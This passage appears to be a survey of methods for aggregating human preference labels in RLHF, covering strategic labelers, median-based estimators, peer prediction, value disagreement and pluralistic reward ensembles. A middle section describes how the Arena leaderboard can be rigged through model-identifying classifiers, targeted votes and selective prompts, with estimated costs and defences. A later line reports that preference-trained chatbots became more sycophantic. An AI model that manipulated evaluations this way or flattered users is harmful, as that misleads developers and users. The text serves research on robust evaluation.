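Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model this situation with k labelers who want different things. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and each labeler judges n comparisons that the learner chose in advance. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest average reward across labelers. A strategic labeler picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would.

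Suppose nine labelers value reply A at 1 point and reply B at 0, while the tenth values B at 1 and A at 0. Reply B also uses bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler answers as though bullet points were worth 10 points, the learner's average for B becomes 1.1, compared with 0.9 for A, so the learner picks B even though its true average is 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make an existing method that maximises average reward choose a policy with almost no value, even though a nearly perfect one is available. More answers do not help, because they only narrow the learner's estimate around the false weights.

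### The cost of making lying unprofitable

A learning method is strategyproof if no source can do better by lying, whatever the others answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method learning from k labelers can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats the learner as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If the learner always follows one labeler, that labeler has no reason to lie, but everyone else may dislike the result. If it can choose only between two fixed options, both may be worthless to everyone.

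### Why a median resists exaggeration

The theorem allows for any preferences. Its conclusion need not hold if the options lie on a line and each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose five people say how many words a summary should have, and their true ideals are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The table shows what happens when the last person changes their answer.

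| Last person's answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | 52 | 50 |
| 100 | 56 | 50 |
| 220 | 80 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the learner uses the mean, the last person can get exactly the length they want by asking for 220 words. The median depends only on the middle answer, so any answer above 50 has the same effect. The last person can move the median only by answering below 50, which makes the summary shorter. Teaming up with the person who wants 60 wouldn't help, since both are already above the median.

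The median ignores how far each person is from the middle, which is also a drawback. If four people hardly care about length and the fifth cares a great deal, the median gives the fifth person's answer no extra weight.

### The median method and its guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to rewards with many features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable):

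1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each labeler's answers.
2. Around each fitted reward, mark out the range of weights that the answers leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

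In the bullet-point example, nine of the ten labelers give bullet points a weight of about zero, so the median stays near zero however large the tenth labeler's weight is.

The method requires that a policy can set each feature independently. Otherwise, a labeler might accept a worse result on one feature to gain on another. Real replies often don't meet this condition, since adding detail usually adds length.

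Under that assumption, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of the order of

κ √(d/n)

where κ is small if the labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. Lying can still pay a little, because the learner estimates each labeler's weights imperfectly and the errors can shift the median. Four times as many answers halve this bound.

If the labelers answer honestly, or use a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of

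√(d/k) + k √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median in place of a mean, and it shrinks as labelers are added. This assumes that the median approaches the mean in a large group, which isn't true if a minority has much stronger preferences than everyone else. The second term comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labelers.

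The two terms are equal when n = k³, which is 15,625 answers from each of 25 labelers, or a million from each of 100. If each labeler gives 1,000 answers, the bound is lowest with about six labelers. The bound is only an upper limit, so a larger group may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Discarding the extremes

The median also limits the influence of sources that only want to do damage. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies experts who each answer the same yes-or-no question. At most k of them are adversaries, who know the truth, see everyone's answers and can coordinate. The others are honest and equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated.

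If the learner must state a probability and its loss is the distance from the truth, the best rule is a truncated mean. The learner discards the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. Suppose seven of ten experts say yes and two of the ten may be adversaries. After discarding two yeses and two noes, the learner has five yeses and one no, so it states 83%. If only two experts say no, it states 100%, because both could be adversaries.

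The extra loss that adversaries cause depends on their share of the experts, not their number. If the share is γ, this loss is of the order of γ/(1 − 2γ), which is 0.125 for a share of 10% and 2 for a share of 40%. Ten adversaries among 100 experts can therefore do about as much damage as 100 among 1,000. The proof requires the share to stay below a limit that depends on how informative the honest answers are.

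### Paying sources for matching answers

Many annotators have no interest in the result and only want to save effort. Liu and colleagues argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that people tend to answer at random if nobody monitors their work. Test questions can prevent this, but only where trusted answers exist. Peer prediction needs no trusted answers, because it pays each source according to how its answers relate to those of other sources.

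The simplest version, output agreement, pays a source whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose Ana and her peer are each right 80% of the time when they read both replies. Their answers then match on 68% of questions, compared with 50% if Ana guesses. At 10 cents per match, reading earns her an extra 1.8 cents per question on average, which is worthwhile if she values the effort at less than that.

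Output agreement fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the longer reply is better in 90% of comparisons. A peer who is right 80% of the time picks the longer reply 74% of the time, so Ana can match 74% of the peer's answers by always picking the longer one. When she has read both replies and prefers the shorter, her peer agrees only 38% of the time, so she can expect to earn less by answering honestly.

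An improved version, correlated agreement, subtracts the rate at which Ana's answers match her peer's answers to different questions. The last row of the table shows the case where all the annotators follow a shared rule that is unrelated to quality and picks the longer reply half the time.

| Strategy | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest effort | 68% | 61.5% | 6.5 |
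| Always the longer reply | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Shared rule | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Under correlated agreement, honest effort earns the highest average score if the peer is honest. But many projects pay a bonus only above a cutoff, so a source might prefer a strategy with a lower average score and a better chance of passing. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore seek the stronger guarantee that honesty gives the best chance of passing any cutoff. They find that no existing mechanism provides this without strong assumptions or changes to its scoring.

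Their new mechanism, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each answer may appear. If Ana gives one answer too often, the mechanism flips some of those answers at random before comparing them with her peer's. With an even split and the numbers above, Ana matches her peer 50% of the time if she always picks the longer reply, and about 54% of the time if she makes an honest effort.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty gives the best chance of passing every cutoff when a question has two possible answers, provided that an honest answer makes the same answer from a peer more likely. In most of their tests, the score responded more strongly to effort, relative to its random variation, than the scores of other mechanisms with the same guarantee. With more than two answers, honesty still gives the best average score, but not necessarily the best chance of passing every cutoff.

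### How collusion defeats peer prediction

All these results assume that Ana's peer is honest. They show that she cannot gain by lying alone, but they don't rule out a group gaining by lying together. In the table, a group that follows the shared rule without reading anything earns nearly eight times as much as one that makes an honest effort.

Annotators can exploit peer prediction without conspiring. If they all paste the questions into the same chatbot, their answers will match closely, and they will earn more than people who do the work. Mixing in some questions with trusted answers would help against annotators who all follow a rule unrelated to quality, but much less against annotators who use a fairly accurate chatbot.

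*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It rewards a model's answer by how much the answer helps an expert model predict another model's answer, on the assumption that honest, informative answers help more. But shared mistakes can also make answers predictable, and Kohli's nine judges made many of the same mistakes without colluding.

### Manipulating a public leaderboard

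Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, found that simple classifiers could identify most models from their replies with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding their names is weak protection. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and raising the lowest-ranked model tested by four places took 381. But any one model appears rarely, so an attacker would have to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.

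An attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on other models, because Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together and a rival's defeat lowers the rival's score. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 dishonest votes by an attacker who knew which models were competing. Voting dishonestly only when the favoured model appeared raised it by 4 places on average, while using every vote raised it by about 10. Even when the favoured model never appeared, it rose 5 or 6 places.

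Random errors do much less harm than targeted ones. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites an analysis in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing three well-chosen votes. A change that small suggests that the top two models were nearly tied. Producing a statistically clear new order took about 13 times as many changes on average across the paper's datasets.

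### Manipulation without a false vote

An attacker can shift a leaderboard's ranking of models while voting honestly, by choosing which prompts to enter. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated users who entered prompts only in a language that suited their favoured model and voted for the better reply. Adding up to 10,000 such votes to about 100,000 real ones raised some models by 15 places. Methods for identifying unreliable sources would not detect this attack, because every vote is sincere. The attack violates the assumption that the prompts are a fair sample.

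Adding other models to the leaderboard can have a similar effect. Bradley–Terry scores behave much like a Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, so A and B are tied. If someone then adds C, which the first voter ranks between A and B and the second ranks last, A has three points and B has two, although neither voter has changed their mind about A and B.

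In the simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised a favoured model by up to 15 places, though most gains were between 1 and 7. Combining added models with selective prompts raised a favoured model by up to 45 places.

### What the defences achieved

According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, almost all of it for building the classifiers. Arena already had bot detection and limits on use. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena's developers began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which make each account and each vote more expensive. If every account could enter only 100 prompts, the attack with 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts. At the time of the study, the developers knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard.

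The study also proposed giving repeated prompts less weight or none. It estimated that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack, because each new prompt would need its own classifier. This estimate may be much too high, because Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 real Arena replies to prompts it had not seen in training.

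Researchers have measured several other defences in simulations.

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending users who abstain 100 times in a row | Removes 80% of the gain from voting only on the favoured model | Attackers can vote at random instead of abstaining |
| Flagging users whose votes differ from the usual pattern | Catches many attackers | With about 20% ordinary votes mixed in, detection falls to 20% and the attacker loses less than 15% of the gain |
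| Discarding votes against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time | Cuts the gain from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 | Also discards honest votes for the weaker model |
| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Cuts the largest gain from added models from 15 places to 8 | The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81 |

The first three results come from Min and colleagues and the last from Fleisig and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering selective prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would limit an attacker's gain from flooding the site with one kind of prompt, but the site would have to choose the right groups. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, selective prompting still raised models by up to 14 places.

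New models' scores are probably easier to manipulate. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, and the site may show new models more often than others. Showing a model more often helps its score settle quickly, but it also gives an attacker more chances to vote on it while it has few honest votes.

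Many honest votes make manipulation harder but do not prevent it. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to dataset size. In their set of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 dishonest ones could raise many models by two or three places. The same share of Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would be about 100,000 votes.

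## When disagreement is a difference of values

Nearly all the methods so far assume that there is one target preference and treat departures from it as errors. Huang and colleagues state this assumption in describing RGPO, writing that a "latent true preference exists" for every comparison. They add that it need not be the only correct answer, since it serves as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. But the algorithm still gives a lower reliability score to anyone who often departs from it. This makes sense for a factual question, such as who the president of South Africa is, but less sense for how long a reply should be, because two careful people can prefer different lengths.

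### A minority that prefers long answers

Suppose 70 of 100 sources prefer short replies and 30 prefer long ones. Each source picks the reply it prefers 90% of the time. If two replies differ only in length, the short one gets 66% of the votes, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives it a lead of about 0.7 points.

A learner that estimates reliability treats "short" as the right answer, so it estimates the majority's accuracy at 90% and the minority's at 10%. If it ignores the minority, the short reply's share rises to 90% and its lead rises to 2.2 points. Signed trust produces the same lead by counting 30 people's votes for long replies as votes for short ones. The more consistently the minority asks for long replies, the more certain the learner becomes that short ones are better.

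Real projects mix different kinds of question. Suppose the other comparisons are about accuracy, and each of the 100 sources picks the more accurate reply 90% of the time. The table shows how the log-odds rule would then weight a member of the minority.

| Share of questions about length | Agreement with the learned ranking | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
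| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

This person judges accuracy as well as anyone else. But when half the questions are about length, the learner discards their accuracy judgments along with their votes for long replies. When three quarters of the questions are about length, it counts their accuracy judgments as evidence for the less accurate reply.

In their paper on TriTrust-PBRL, Hosseini and colleagues write that negative trust is appropriate only when annotators share an objective, and that otherwise "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences".

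The same problem can affect the choice of AI judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, and simulates a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper recommends variants of the test for projects that want to represent each perspective.

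### Telling error from a stable difference

An even split of votes could mean that everyone is guessing, that half the voters firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes cannot distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

Asking the same people again can reveal a firm split. Count a vote for one option as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and let τ be the variance between people's average answers. Then

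τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person contradicts themselves)

In the example about length, two people picked at random disagree 45% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time, so τ is about 0.54. If everyone had the same taste, the two rates would be equal and τ would be zero. Repeating a question can't distinguish guessing from having no preference, but offering a "no preference" option can.

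The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their taste is accounted for. If someone remembers a mistaken first answer and repeats it, the error will look like a taste. A stable difference can also come from something other than values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and that all three can be perfectly consistent. A saboteur who reverses every answer can also be perfectly consistent.

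Measuring τ for a single question takes many answers. To classify one question with 95% confidence when its values lie 0.2 from the cutoffs, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 ordinary answers. Their simulations needed only 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 repeats per question. Even that is more than most projects could collect, so a project would have to pool many questions and accept an average across them.

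### How stable people's preferences are

People's general wishes seem much more stable than their individual choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when participants both rated and ranked the same four chatbots in one session, the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

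*DRACULA* (2026) asked 18 users to choose again, after five months, which actions they wanted an AI research assistant to take. The overlap with their first choices was 0.67, where 1 means identical. Some users' choices were much more stable than others'.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 32%. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent, they can't be used to estimate how much of the disagreement between people is error. Wording also affected scores. One annotator in PluriHarms gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

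Studies of why annotators disagree suggest a larger role for taste. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, while factual errors or broken output played a part in 14% and 24%. A dispute could have several causes. These findings are compatible with the evidence that annotators are inconsistent, since someone who mildly prefers long replies may still pick a short one next week. Reading the replies can show that a disagreement is reasonable, but not that the same people would disagree in the same way again.

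Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 votes on Arena to estimate how users' tastes vary. Accuracy mattered most to users on average. Only 9% preferred shorter replies, but 46% disliked emoji and 42% preferred a reply without a table. In their simulation, a system that chose among ten models' replies using only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time. When the system also used the user's tastes, it won 65% of the time. The estimates treat every vote as coming from a different person, so some of the apparent variation in tastes may come from individuals changing their minds.

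*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the overall ranking. The correlation averaged only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 using Elo ratings, another way of scoring wins and losses. This large gap suggests that the 0.04 figure partly reflects unstable estimates.

Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on people and found a small gain. Participants compared four chatbots, including one trained on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also learned a profile of each person. They picked the personalised version first in 31.8% of trials and the pooled version in 28.5%. After longer conversations, this difference was no longer statistically significant. This is some evidence that a single target for everyone works well, but the original dataset had only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few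 to learn someone's tastes.

Demographic groups were a poor guide to what individuals wanted. A chatbot given the participant's age, gender, job status and similar details in its instructions averaged 52 points out of 100, compared with 65 for the version trained on personal ratings. Part of the difference came from the demographic chatbot's shorter replies. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey on annotator disagreement, likewise treats individual and group factors as separate causes of disagreement that a model has to represent differently.

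### Grouping sources before judging them

One response is to group sources by their opinions and judge each source only against its own group. The learner

1. measures how often each pair of sources agrees,
2. groups the sources that agree most,
3. estimates reliability within each group, and
4. fits a separate reward for each group.

Suppose half the questions in the example are about length and half about accuracy. Two members of the same group agree 82% of the time, and members of different groups agree 50% of the time. After grouping, people who prefer long replies match their own group's verdict 90% of the time, so they count as reliable. Someone who clicks at random matches either group's verdict half the time, so they still get a weight of zero.

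This works only if the sources have answered enough of the same questions. With 20 shared questions, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 10 percentage points, so the two groups are fairly easy to separate, but with four it moves the rate by 20 points or more. The designer also has to limit the number of groups, because a source in a group of its own has no one to disagree with and looks perfectly reliable. Using only one group brings back the original problem.

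In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object that grouping people assumes their preferences carry over from one context to another. They cite evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and note that small groups may provide too little data to train a reward.

Grouping is also easy to exploit. If a company runs 30 accounts that always favour its products, those accounts will agree with one another more than honest people do. The learner will put them in a group, rate them as highly reliable and fit a reward to their answers. An estimate based on the whole crowd would at least have given their answers less weight where the honest majority disagreed.

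### Several rewards that match the split of opinion

Halpern and colleagues' alternative needs neither groups nor source labels. It learns several reward functions, called an ensemble, and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any two replies, the total weight of the rewards that prefer the first should equal the share of people who prefer it. In symbols, the ensemble's share is

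p̂ = Σ α_j × [1 if r_j prefers the first reply, 0 otherwise]

where α_j is the weight of reward r_j. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over pairs of replies is at most ε, where p* is the true share. In the length example, a single reward that prefers short replies has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two rewards with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have an error of zero.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however large the crowd is. This is because an ensemble that copies the preferences of k people picked at random has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. Twenty-five rewards are therefore enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. No efficient algorithm can find a perfect match in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions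 are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The practical method builds an approximate match one reward at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of votes each reply received.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted shares from the observed ones.
3. Train another reward model on the remaining differences.
4. Add it to the ensemble, choose new weights for all the rewards, and return to step 2.

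Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, three of them with human votes. Ensembles of two to four rewards matched the votes better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off after about six. In this comparison, a single reward predicts a share of either 0% or 100% for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 70% share by scoring the short reply 0.85 points higher, but a chatbot trained to maximise that reward would still always give short replies.

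The benefit to users depends on how the system uses the ensemble. If it picks a reward at random in proportion to the weights, users in the example get the length they prefer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always giving short replies would satisfy 70%. Letting users choose, or showing them both versions, could satisfy everyone. But random choice preserves variety, which Halpern and colleagues consider especially valuable in creative work.

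The method also treats random errors as opinions, because it assumes that every annotator has a fixed ranking. In the example, it would learn a split of 66 to 34 instead of 70 to 30. Annotators who chose at random would look like two equal camps with opposite rankings. The method can't recover the real camps from anonymous votes either. If half the people want short, formal replies and the other half have the reverse ranking, the votes on every pair split evenly. An ensemble with one reward for short, casual replies and another with the reverse ranking would match those votes just as well, although nobody holds either view.

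An organised group gets influence in proportion to its share of the votes. A group that casts 5% of the votes could obtain a reward with a weight of 5%, and a system that picks rewards at random in proportion to their weights would then apply that group's preferences to one user in twenty. Under a single majority reward, the same group would often have no effect.

Halpern and colleagues offer some protection by removing outliers. They measure how often a reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and call it an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest rate any reward could achieve, plus an allowance for calibration error. The designer chooses β, which is not a source's reliability here. Suppose every question is about length and the ensemble matches the votes perfectly. With β = 2, the rule removes any minority smaller than a third, including the 30% who prefer long replies. With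 β = 3, it removes only minorities smaller than a quarter. The rule therefore removes small groups and keeps large ones, whether or not they are sincere. It would also miss a group that answers like everyone else except on one company's products, because that group's overall rate of disagreement is low.

### Judging reliability on factual questions only

A simpler approach is to measure reliability only on questions with a factual answer, not on questions of taste. In the example, both camps are right on 90% of the factual questions, so neither loses influence. Sources that click at random score 50%, so the learner can drop them.

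The learner can also use the factual score to correct the vote on length. If sources misreport their own preference as often as they get facts wrong, 10% of the time, the true share who prefer short replies is

(0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 70%

The questions have to ask which reply is correct, not which one is better, because someone might know which reply is correct and still vote for the other. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users give no weight to accuracy when they choose between replies, although errors by the AI judge that scored accuracy may have affected this figure.

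Also, annotators who answer factual questions carefully may not be as careful with matters of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently. The correction above would be too small for these annotators.

An organised group can defeat this method by answering the factual questions honestly, just as a source that recognises test questions can. The group then has full influence on questions of taste. Since a sincere minority and a group imitating one can give identical answers, the project needs outside evidence about who its sources are. Inviting a random sample of users and verifying their identities would limit a group to roughly its share of the population. The project would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. For example, a patients' association might organise its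 members to vote for more detailed medical answers, but the members may sincerely want those answers.

### When a single target is right

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. In the first case there is a correct label, so the project should resolve the disagreement. For example, it does not need a separate reward model for people who prefer a reply that names the wrong president.

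Saravanan and colleagues suggest a similar rule based on measurements. If many people have no preference, the system should ask for more information or abstain. If people have preferences, the system should personalise when τ is high and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. The researchers do not claim that every stable disagreement deserves to be preserved.

Some systems have to act the same way for everyone. A robot in a shared kitchen can put the knives in only one place, and a chatbot has to refuse dangerous requests from all users, because refusing only those who want refusals would protect nobody. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a standard on safety, and think that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be better than answers that match the spread of opinion.

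Giving people what they consistently reward can also be a mistake. Both chatbots that Kirk and colleagues trained on preferences became more sycophantic and more likely to seek a personal relationship with the user. Participants rated replies with these traits higher, although the long-term effects may be harmful.

A project that needs a single policy still has to choose how to weigh people's interests. Suppose each of the 70 people who prefer short replies loses 1 point when a reply is long, and each of the other 30 loses 3 points when a reply is short. The group loses 90 points in total if replies are always short and 70 if they are always long. A majority vote would choose short replies, while a rule that maximises the total would choose long ones.

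Comparisons alone cannot show whether people differ in values or in reliability, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on β multiplied by the score gap. Someone who cares three times as much about length gives the same pattern of answers as someone who is three times as reliable. Factual questions could help separate the two if people answer them as carefully as they make comparisons. Without some such assumption, a learner that attributes all differences between people to β will treat strong feelings as reliability, or as sabotage if few people share them.
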